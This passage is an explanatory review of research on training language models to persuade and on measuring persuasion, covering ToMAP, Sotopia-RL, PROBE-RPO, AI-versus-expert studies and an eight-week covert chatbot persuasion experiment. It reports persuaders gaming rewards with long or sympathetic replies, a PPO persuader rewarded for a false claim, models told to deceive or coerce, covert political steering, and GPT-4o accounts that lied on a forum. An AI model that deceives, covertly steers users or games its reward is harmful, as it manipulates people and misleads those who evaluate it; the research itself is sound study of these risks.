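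Cheng and You measured disclosure in the larger, untrained models by how similar their successive messages were. The messages became less similar as the conversation went on, which could mean that the models were releasing information gradually or that they were changing the subject. For the trained model, they offer only sample conversations. In one, about banning smartphones for under-16s, the untrained model repeats its case for three rounds, while the GRPO version first concedes that too much screen time can do harm. The concession could be a useful tactic, but the GRPO version's replies are also about three times as long, and length alone may have impressed the listener.

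### Listeners who don't follow Bayes' rule

Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested whether models can play listeners with specific ways of reasoning. They used 1,102 Old Bailey trials in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled how strongly each piece of evidence supported guilt. One type of listener follows a rule from the economist David Grether:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A listener with α and β both equal to 1 follows Bayes' rule, and one with β below 1 underreacts to evidence.

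This changes what the prosecutor should do. Her investigation implicates guilty defendants 7/3 times as often as innocent ones, which is just enough to convince a Bayesian judge. A judge with α at 1 and β at 0.5 would put the probability of guilt at only 0.40 and acquit everyone. To convince him, she has to cut the share of innocent defendants it implicates from 43% to 18%, and she then wins convictions in 43% of all cases. A persuader trained only with Bayesian listeners may therefore have learned the wrong tactics for listeners who aren't Bayesian.

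The researchers used GRPO to train three small persuaders with GPT-5-mini as the listener. In one version, its prompt always told it to follow Bayes' rule. In the other, the rule varied. They then tested each persuader with a mixture of listeners, again played by GPT-5-mini. The table gives the average change in the listener's probability:

| Persuader | Untrained | Trained with Bayesian listeners | Trained with varied listeners |
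|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.406 | – | – |

All three small models ended up outperforming GPT-5-mini as persuaders. The test mixture resembled the varied training, which gives the last column an advantage. In a second test, the researchers set up the listeners by fitting Grether's rule to real verdicts from 446 court sessions. Varied training again helped Llama (0.440 compared with 0.257) and Qwen (0.344 compared with 0.204), but Mistral did slightly worse with it (0.390 compared with 0.419).

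These gains look much larger than Cheng and You's, perhaps partly because their listener was a poor judge of evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to follow Bayes' rule. It convicted in 31% of cases when shown the evidence most favourable to the defence and in 47% when shown the evidence most favourable to the prosecution. GPT-5's rates were 22% and 87%. Training can improve small listeners, since their answers can be scored against the correct probability under each rule. GRPO with a reward for closeness to that probability reduced three small models' errors by 26.5% on average.

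### What a reported belief can stand for

The juror model's 0.90 is just text it generated when asked for a number. But within a group, the same model answers the same question about the same case, so differences between its answers are reasonable evidence of which argument works better on that model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* that GRPO can tolerate an imperfect reward if it ranks the attempts correctly. An error that all attempts share cancels out, so if the juror model overstated every final probability by 0.05, the advantages would be the same. But if it added 0.05 only for replies longer than 200 words, training would make the persuader write longer replies.

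It is much less clear that the number represents a person's belief. Cheng and You asked 45 people to assess 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener. They judged the direction of the listener's response reasonable in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. However, under the instructions, becoming more supportive, becoming more opposed or not changing could each be reasonable. The participants also didn't report whether the arguments had persuaded them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* proposes a listener that stores its beliefs in an explicit probability network and updates them after each message, instead of generating a new number each time.

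A frozen listener also doesn't learn from earlier conversations, so a trick that works once can keep earning rewards throughout training.

One of Cheng and You's sample conversations concerns the claim that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The listener calls this "a basic scientific fact" but says in the same reply that it is neutral about it. The PPO-trained persuader answers with a long explanation, in which it falsely states that the melting point gradually rises as the ice gets warmer. The listener replies that the explanation has increased its confidence, which counts as a success under the reward.

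## Rewarding single turns and predicting the listener's objections

Suppose Maya takes five turns to persuade Dev to buy a carbon monoxide alarm. She asks why he doesn't have one, calls him childish, repeats the price, offers to fit the alarm herself and asks him to order it today. An outcome reward doesn't show which turn persuaded him, and GRPO gives all five the same advantage, so training makes the insult more likely along with the offer. Training on enough conversations should correct this, because insults will appear more often in the failed ones. But each conversation takes a lot of compute, and the correction takes more conversations when more turns share one reward.

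Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. They have tried to solve it by giving each turn its own reward, based on the listener's stated opinion, a judge model's ratings or the probabilities inside the listener model.

### ToMAP: rewarding the change in agreement

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) splits each conversation into single turns. The persuader sees a claim and the conversation so far, writes one argument, and earns a reward based on how the listener's agreement changes. During training, the listener was Qwen2.5-7B, which had no persona and started opposed to the claim.

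Language models sometimes agree with both a statement and its opposite, so the software asks about both. The listener rates each from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), and its agreement score is:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A listener that partly agrees with the claim (3) and partly disagrees with its opposite (1) scores 0.75. If it fully agrees with both, it scores 0.5, the same as a neutral listener.

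The reward divides a gain by the room left to gain, and a loss by the room left to lose:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before), if agreement rises

reward = (S after − S before) / S before, if agreement falls

For example, a turn that raises agreement from 0.2 to 0.6 earns a reward of 0.5, because it achieves 0.4 of a possible 0.8 gain. Raising agreement from 0.8 to 0.9 earns the same reward. Han and colleagues chose this design because they expect further gains to be harder when a listener already mostly agrees. But it magnifies small fluctuations near the top of the scale. If a listener at 0.875 raises one rating by a single step, the persuader earns the maximum reward of 1, while the same step from 0.25 earns only 0.17.

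ToMAP is short for "Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think. Before each turn, the persuader receives three arguments the listener might hold against the claim, and an estimate of how strongly the listener agrees with each. The persuader model writes these arguments itself when prompted for reasons someone would support the opposite claim. A small neural network estimates the listener's agreement on a five-point scale from the conversation so far. It picks the right point 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o and 20% for guessing.

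In a sample prompt, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. The listener's estimated agreement is 8 out of 8 with the argument that the vice president supports the president's work, but only 4 out of 8 with the argument about breaking ties in the Senate. The persuader could use these estimates to attack the tie-breaking argument, which the listener is least sure of.

PPO training took 200 steps of about 400 seconds each on five graphics cards, or roughly 22 hours. The reward also included small penalties for long or repetitive arguments. The table shows the average gain in agreement, in percentage points, after three turns from each side:

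| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B as listener | Llama-3.1-8B as listener | Phi-4 as listener | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |
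| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |

Han and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen version's average gain was 39.4% larger than GPT-4o's, but they acknowledge that its lead over Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-R1 is marginal. With Phi-4 as the listener, it did worse than all three larger models and hardly better than before training. The Llama version is more impressive because it roughly matched the best of the larger models with Phi-4 and clearly beat them with the other two listeners.

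The predictions helped only after training. Giving them to the untrained Qwen model slightly lowered its gain with the Qwen listener, from 8.4 to 8.2 points. A version trained with the counterarguments but no agreement estimates gained 11.9 points, less than reinforcement learning alone. Using the listener's actual agreement instead of the estimates gave a gain of 19.4 points, almost the same as ToMAP's 19.2. Surprisingly, the estimates worked about as well even though they are wrong two times in five. Perhaps a rough indication of which objection is weakest is enough. A version trained with random estimates would have shown how much the estimates matter, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

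Rewarding only the immediate change in agreement also undervalues questions. When Maya asks Dev why he has no alarm, answering doesn't change his opinion, so the question earns no reward even if it makes her later offer possible. ToMAP still did well in longer conversations. When Han and colleagues extended them to ten turns, it finished 10.6 points ahead of the version without predictions, which had levelled off.

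### Judges that score each reply

A judge that reads the finished conversation can credit a question for what it led to. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) used this approach to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Sotopia, a simulator in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. In one persuasion task, a character named Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy film. Other tasks involve negotiation or cooperation.

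GPT-4o rates how fully a character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and then how much each of the character's turns contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward for a turn is the product of the two. If Donovan's goal score is 9 and his offer to buy Noah a tea has a contribution of 1, the offer gets a reward of 9. A remark with a contribution of 1/3 gets 3. GPT-4o does the same for how much the conversation improved the relationship and how much the character learned. The software puts the three rewards on a common scale and averages them.

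These labels depend on what happened later, which isn't known when the model chooses its next reply. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the labels from the conversation up to that point. They then used GRPO to train the speaker one turn at a time.

Their experiments give the best evidence that credit assignment matters. On 14 hard scenarios, a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations averaged a goal score of 6.76, and reinforcement learning raised it to 7.81. But when GPT-4o labeled each turn without seeing the rest of the conversation, the score after reinforcement learning was 6.69, no better than imitation alone. In a comparison that used only the goal score, giving every turn the full final score produced 5.61, worse than imitation alone, while multiplying the final score by each turn's contribution produced 7.21.

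GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored these results. Yu and colleagues argue that the model hadn't merely learned to write what GPT-4o scores highly, because its scores from four other judge models also improved. Human ratings support this only in part. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the score from GPT-4o by 0.60 points, but the score from human annotators by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89. The trained model's turns were also about twice as long as the imitation model's (77 words versus 37), and the extra length may raise scores from model judges more than scores from people.

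The characters also became worse at keeping secrets. Their average score across all scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0. Perhaps revealing a secret helps build a relationship, which the reward encouraged. Better credit assignment doesn't discourage lying. Yu and colleagues mention negotiators who use a misleading claim to get a better deal. A judge that correctly identified the claim as the decisive turn would give it the most credit.

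The training used about 213 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards, nine-tenths of it for GRPO, in addition to GPT-4o's labelling.

*PersuaRL*, the motor-insurance project, scores each reply without waiting to see what follows. Its reward has five parts:

| Part | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.15 | Wording typical of the persuasion strategy that a classifier predicts from the customer's message |
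| Intent | 0.15 | Wording close to messages with the same intent as the customer's, such as asking the price |
| Context | 0.20 | Similarity in meaning to the conversation, especially the customer's last message |
| Non-repetition | 0.15 | Few words in common with the previous reply |
| Judge | 0.35 | A high rating for persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement from a language model built for grading |

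None of these parts depends on whether the customer changes their mind, because the customer's messages come from finished dialogues and stay the same whatever the model writes. The judge gives its top rating only to replies that, among other things, "reframe[] the product as essential", which could reward selling cover to people who don't need it. The weights are also fairly arbitrary. The researchers tried nine combinations and chose the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its score of 3.91723 was almost identical to the runner-up's 3.91726.

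PersuaRL uses reinforcement learning to train a selector that chooses which of four helper models to consult about the customer's intent, mood, key terms and a suitable strategy. The model that writes the replies instead learns by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own replies. Human annotators gave the Llama version 4.36 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.46 for fine-tuning alone, but these are readers' ratings and don't show whether the replies would sell insurance. Each model took 25 to 28 hours to train on one A100, and generating replies takes 1.4 times as long as with fine-tuning alone. The system also used insurance sales language in another field, offering "comprehensive coverage options" when a tourist asked about the facilities at a beach resort.

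### PROBE-RPO: hidden questions to the listener

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* introduces a method called PROBE-RPO, which gets its turn rewards from the listener model. After each reply from the listener, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question. It does this for three questions:

- Has the persuader shown real understanding of what worries me?
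- Is the persuader persuasive, for example by using suitable strategies?
- Am I more open to the proposal than I was before?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can read off how likely "yes" and "no" are. It then deletes the copy, and the persuader never sees the questions or the answers. For each question, the software subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes", which gives a score s between −1 and 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" has 0.1, s is 0.8. The listener's belief B is the average of the three scores, and each turn earns half the change in belief:

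B = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

Rewarding the change in the listener's belief gives the persuader no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the difference between the listener's final and initial beliefs, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation.

There is also an outcome reward of 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the persuader's strategy. The advantage of turn t combines both kinds of reward:

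Aₜ = A(outcome) + Σ (λrₛ − μ), summed over turn t and every later turn s

A(outcome) is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The weight λ sets how much the turn rewards count, and μ is the average of λr over all turns in the group.

The table applies this to the conversation in which a lab manager asks a scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. The beliefs and turn rewards are real, but the last column uses hypothetical values of 0.5 for λ, 0.05 for μ and 1 for the outcome advantage.

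| Turn | Persuader's move | Belief afterwards | Turn reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what is behind the scientist's concern | −1.00 | 0.000 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Presents the extra work as a matter of credibility, not bureaucracy | −0.98 | 0.010 | 1.30 |
| 3 | Proposes a concrete 30-day plan | 0.45 | 0.716 | 1.35 |
| 4 | Lets the scientist set the terms | 0.94 | 0.242 | 1.04 |
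| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.97 |

The opening question earned no reward itself, but its advantage is almost as large as the plan's because the sum includes the rewards from later turns. The method still doesn't show whether the plan would have worked without the question. Maya's insult would also share the credit for her later offer, minus whatever progress she lost by insulting Dev.

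### Results and the weight of the turn rewards

The researchers trained versions of their small Qwen persuader with different rewards and tested them on PersuArena's 120 test profiles, all played by Qwen3-14B. They also tested five models that were given only a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best among those five.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
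|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| GRPO, outcome and strategy judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

PROBE-RPO's advantage over the best GRPO version came from listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided. Rejections were more common with PROBE-RPO than with that version.

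The turn rewards worked only when their weight, λ, was moderate. After 60 training steps, full acceptance was 21.7% with λ at 0, 52.5% at 0.5 and 25.0% at 1. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the run with λ at 0 reached 35.8% by step 80 and the best result with λ at 1 was 30.0%. The researchers trained only one model at each weight, so some of the gap could be luck.

With λ at 0, 21% of groups had four identical outcome rewards, so the persuader learned nothing from them. With λ at 0.5, only 10% had identical outcome rewards, and the turn rewards still distinguished between the attempts in most of those. With λ at 1, the persuader raised the listener's final belief as much as the best model did but closed far fewer deals, even though the acceptance rate during training was highest with λ at 1.

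The trained persuader also worked when the listeners were played by models it had not trained with. On 60 of the profiles, it won full acceptance from 75% of listeners when GPT-5.6 Luna played them and 45% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, compared with 52% when Qwen3-14B did. It beat all three prompted persuaders in this test, whichever model played the listeners. This makes it less likely that the persuader only learned phrases that work on Qwen.

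After training, the persuader usually asked questions before proposing anything. About 80% of its opening turns contained a question about the listener's concerns, and detailed plans and requests for a decision were most common in the middle of the conversation. Every persuader's prompt included the advice "Diagnose first" and an instruction to build a case before making a request. The strategy judge also gave credit for asking open questions before arguing. The researchers therefore overstate their finding when they describe this pattern as emerging from training without explicit instruction. Training seems to have taught a small model to follow this advice well.

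### Pleasing the probes without winning agreement

A persuader can score well on the hidden questions by being sympathetic. Maya could describe Dev's annoyance with his old alarm perfectly and never give him a reason to buy a new one. Similarly, the untrained Qwen model's listeners came to feel understood, but they didn't find it persuasive or become more open to its proposals.

The researchers labelled 5,108 persuader turns to see which moves went with higher turn rewards and which went with acceptance. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, went with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but had the lowest turn rewards of any move. Open questions had the highest turn rewards and no clear link to acceptance. A persuader trained mainly on the probes would therefore learn to keep asking and sympathising. High scores don't guarantee a decision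 either. Claude Haiku 4.5's conversation with the scientist was inconclusive even though belief had reached its maximum of 1 by the sixth turn.

The outcome reward counters this, and the software removes any decision label that the persuader writes. The researchers also checked whether the outcome reward and the judge's strategy score rose together during training, since a persuader that won acceptance by cheating might get a worse strategy score. The two rose together when λ was 0 or 0.5, but diverged slightly when it was 1. This check is limited because Qwen3-14B played the listener, answered the hidden questions and judged the strategy, so an argument that exploits a weakness in that model could raise all the scores at once.

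A persuader could also get high probe scores and full acceptance by pressuring the listener or inventing evidence. A favourable impression of the persuader raises the score on all three questions, and none of them covers whether its claims are true. The researchers suggest adding a question about whether the listener feels pressured, with "yes" counting against the persuader, but they haven't tested this or tried the persuader on people.

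## How persuasive success is measured, in simulation and with people

Suppose a model playing Maya talks to Dev about carbon monoxide alarms. A judge model reads the conversation and gives her 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. The model playing Dev raises his willingness to buy an alarm from 30 to 70. A real tenant who has the same conversation goes from 30 to 41, while similar tenants who chat about football go from 30 to 33, so the effect is 8 points. Three months later, he still has no alarm. These results are compatible because each one measures something different:

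| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge's rating | How persuasive the conversation looks to a reader | Whether the listener's mind changed; the judge may simply like long replies |
| Simulated listener's stated belief | An answer from the model playing the listener | Whether a person would respond the same way |
| Human attitude change against a control group | How far the conversation moved people's answers | Whether the claims were true, whether the change lasts, and whether anyone would have the conversation without being paid |
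| Behaviour, such as a donation | What people did | Why they did it, and whether they would do it with more at stake |

Attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information are good at changing attitudes, but they did less to make people take political action.

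Ratings taken only before and after a conversation also don't show how beliefs change during it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 argued with US adults, who rated their belief after each of its messages. Of 84 people, 44 barely moved (0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). The other 40 moved by 0.44 on average, mostly early on, and then partly drifted back. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well. The groups may be less distinct than these averages suggest, because the clustering method would have produced groups even if movement varied smoothly from person to person. Answering the same question repeatedly may also change people's answers.

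### Rankings that depend on the simulated listener

A simulated listener is useful for training only if better arguments persuade it more. The belief-tracing researchers tested this by comparing GPT-5 with a persuader that makes no arguments and only repeats, on every turn, that the proposition is true or that it is false. They used 27 debate topics and three simulated listeners. One listener was a language model with an ordinary prompt, and another had a prompt that also described related beliefs.

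The third listener was a *Bayesian network*, which stored a probability for the proposition and for a few related beliefs. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos damage attention should also become more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. A language model split each message into separate claims, the software adjusted the beliefs those claims affected, and the language model then wrote the listener's reply.

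The researchers also ranked the repeating persuader against five leading models, with 405 conversations for each pairing of persuader and listener:

| Simulated listener | Extra movement from repetition, compared with GPT-5 | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.076 | 2nd |
| Prompt describing related beliefs | +0.098 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6th |

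With the ordinary prompt, a persuader that only repeated one sentence was more persuasive than four of the five leading models. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's belief stayed at 0.03 when GPT-5 argued but rose to 0.92 when the persuader just repeated its sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian network than with the other two listeners.

The prompted listeners were often easier to move in one direction than the other. One listener started at 0.01, almost certain that felons should not regain the right to vote, and GPT-5 moved it to 0.93. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite side, it didn't move at all. GRPO would cancel some of this bias because all attempts in a group argue the same side, but it would not stop a persuader from learning that repetition works.

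These results show that the choice of simulator can change which persuader looks best, but they are weaker evidence that the Bayesian network is right. The network scales each claim's effect by how much the claim uses logic, emotion or authority, so a bare assertion has little effect partly by design. The researchers did not test the repeating persuader on people. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), and rated those from the ordinary prompt lower, at 65. But when the researchers used the simulators to predict particular people's beliefs on one topic, the average errors were almost identical, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both prompted listeners.

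### Causal estimates of influence between agents

Success can be measured by the listener's decision instead of its stated belief. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one model ask another to approve a request that the listener's written guidelines gave it reason to reject. The listeners were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In some runs the persuader was instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce the listener, and in others it was given no instruction to influence the listener.

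The simplest estimate compares the approval rate across all runs with an instruction to the rate across all runs without one. It measures the effect of giving the instruction, whether or not the model obeys. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs, so a small effect could mean either that models are bad at coercion or that they refuse to try it.

To get closer to measuring persuasive ability, the researchers also ran an analysis limited to runs in which the persuader made an attempt and followed its other instructions. But this breaks the fair comparison that assignment created, because models that agree to threaten someone may also argue better or worse than those that refuse.

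The *complier average causal effect* avoids this selection by using every run. It divides the effect of the instruction by the increase in attempts that the instruction caused. The published figures for coercion imply an increase of about 60 percentage points, so an overall effect of 5.7 points becomes 5.7 / 0.6, or about 9.5 points per attempt. The table gives increases in the approval rate, in percentage points:

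| Instruction | All runs | Attempts only | Complier average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

The last column assumes that the instruction affects approval only by causing attempts. Smith and colleagues found this was only partly true. Allowing for this lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and about 6 points for coercion.

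All these estimates also include the benefit of asking again, because persuaders with an instruction could continue after a rejection, while runs without one ended at the listener's first decision. The labels are also imprecise, since 57% of persuasion runs contained a false claim even though the prompt forbade fabrication, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The first row therefore gives the effect of telling a model to persuade, which differs from the effect of honest argument by an unknown amount.

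In a separate test, two models negotiated a meeting time. With instructions to persuade, one model got its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%. But 34.9% of runs ended without a meeting, often because the persuader turned down a compromise. Its average outcome hardly changed, so counting only wins would have made the instructions look very successful.

### AI against expert human persuaders

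*AI out-persuades expert humans*, published in June 2026, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 human listeners. In the attitude experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. A control group had a non-political chat with GPT-4o. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and were instructed to supply information.

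To find good human opponents, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

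| Human persuaders | Number | Effect above control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament players | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

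The limits may have changed how human the AI seemed as well as how much information it gave, since listeners rated the slower AI as more human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. Some of the AI's advantage over debaters could therefore come from listeners recognising it as an AI.

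Measuring attitude change also doesn't show whether people learned anything true. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

For the donation experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, just over three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

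This is real behaviour, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. Linch (2026) makes this objection in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* and considers the paper's conclusion overstated. The canvassers also had to type, though much of their experience was presumably face to face.

Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted listeners again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. When listeners made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

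### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged for the persuasive conversation to happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks:

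- In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, when the topic fitted naturally.
- The control group used the same assistant without this instruction.
- The open-persuasion group also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

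Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If each supporter of a $1,500 monthly payment counted as a yes vote in a referendum, the open conversation would have moved the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

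Part of the explanation is that the topic rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the assistant for all groups. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. The assistant would have had even fewer chances to raise other political topics, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

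The complier average causal effect shows how much of the gap is explained by the rarity of the message. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who received the message because of their assignment, which is a fifth of the 0.36 measured in the open conversation. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the covert group would have moved by about 0.18. Rarity therefore halves the effect, and something else must explain the further fivefold drop.

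The covert messages were much weaker than the open ones. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation, and the covert conversations were about something else. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to favour it. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, so subtle instructions can work when the conversation is about the topic.

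Timing probably also matters. People in the open-persuasion group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimate per person reached was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. This comparison was not planned in advance, and people who had a late opening may differ from the others.

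Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If it shrank as much as the AI's effect did in the expert comparison, to about 14% of its original size, it would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.05 within a year. That is a rough calculation across different topics and countries, but it suggests that some of the tenfold gap comes from measuring one effect at its peak.

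The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Laboratory experiments measure how far a persuasive conversation changes the views of people who have one, while the field experiment's result also reflects how rarely such conversations happen and how little the chatbot can say without being obvious. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but even this restrained version made people in the covert group slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

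### The dispute over real-world effects

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuaders were as powerful as laboratory studies suggest, their effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli looks for them in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations drew much engagement from real audiences.

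He explains this by calling experiments "easy-mode persuasion", since participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and tend to trust the AI by default. Simon similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

The texting figure is Tadepalli's best evidence. Even if each person who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift across everyone contacted would be only 0.17 points. The election results are much weaker evidence. An advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls taken after an advertisement ran would also include most of its effect. A one-point effect could decide a close election, but it would be hard to detect among everything else that affects the result.

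Linch accepts that there is a gap between the laboratory and the real world, and puts current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader. But he argues that experiments may also underestimate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for ChangeMyView, GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts with GPT-4o on the forum itself, and these changed people's minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of users. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lying helped, but it does suggest that experiments with ethical limits can miss tactics that a malicious persuader would use.

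Another reply is that attention is scarce mainly when the persuader has to bring up the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy has already brought it up, which may be why sponsored recommendations worked so well in the shopping experiment described earlier. Although that was also an experiment, its setting is closer to how people use chatbots. People bring up politics with chatbots less often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

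AI could also matter without being more persuasive than existing methods, if it is cheaper. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that today's abilities are not the limit and that models could soon become more persuasive than the best humans. The election results can't test this argument because it is about future models.

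The evidence on current systems supports Tadepalli's claims about reach more than those about persuasive ability. Velez and colleagues found both large and tiny effects in the same population and on the same issue, so the laboratory effects are unlikely to be due simply to unusual participants.

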